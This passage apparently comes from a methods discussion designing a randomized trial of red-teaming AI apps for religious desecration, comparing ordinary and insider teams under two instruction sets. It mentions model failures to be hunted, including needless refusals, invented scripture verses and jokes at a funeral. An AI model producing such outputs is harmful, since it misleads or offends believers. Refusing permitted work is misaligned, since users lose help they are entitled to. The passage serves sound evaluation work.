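If insiders catch more desecration than ordinary teams do, the reason may simply be that nobody asks ordinary teams to look for it. The trial should therefore randomly assign teams to one of two sets of instructions, only one of which mentions desecration.

| Team | Usual instructions | Instructions that name desecration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shows what current practice finds | Shows how much better instructions help |
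| Insider | Shows what insiders notice without a hint | Shows what insiders add once everyone knows what to look for |

The main result would be the number of distinct failures that one kind of team finds and the other misses. Failures should include needless refusals as well as irreverence. Researchers should run each successful prompt several times, because the apps in IMDA's 2026 exercise sometimes gave different replies to the same prompt. A separate panel of believers, dissenters and outsiders would then judge the outputs without knowing who had found them.

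The sample-size formula also applies to teams. Suppose ordinary teams find two confirmed failures on average, insider teams find four, and the standard deviation is two. The trial would need about 16 teams of each kind, half with each set of instructions. The trial would need 16 teams in every cell of the table, or 64 in all, to compare any two cells with the same precision.

If ordinary teams do as well as insiders once their instructions mention desecration, the developer can rewrite its instructions and save the cost of special recruitment. If insiders still find failures that the whole panel recognises, such as invented verses or jokes at a funeral, the developer has good reason to keep them on the team permanently. Insiders may also find outputs that only strict believers count as failures. That would show a real disagreement, but the developer would still have to decide whether to change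 the model.
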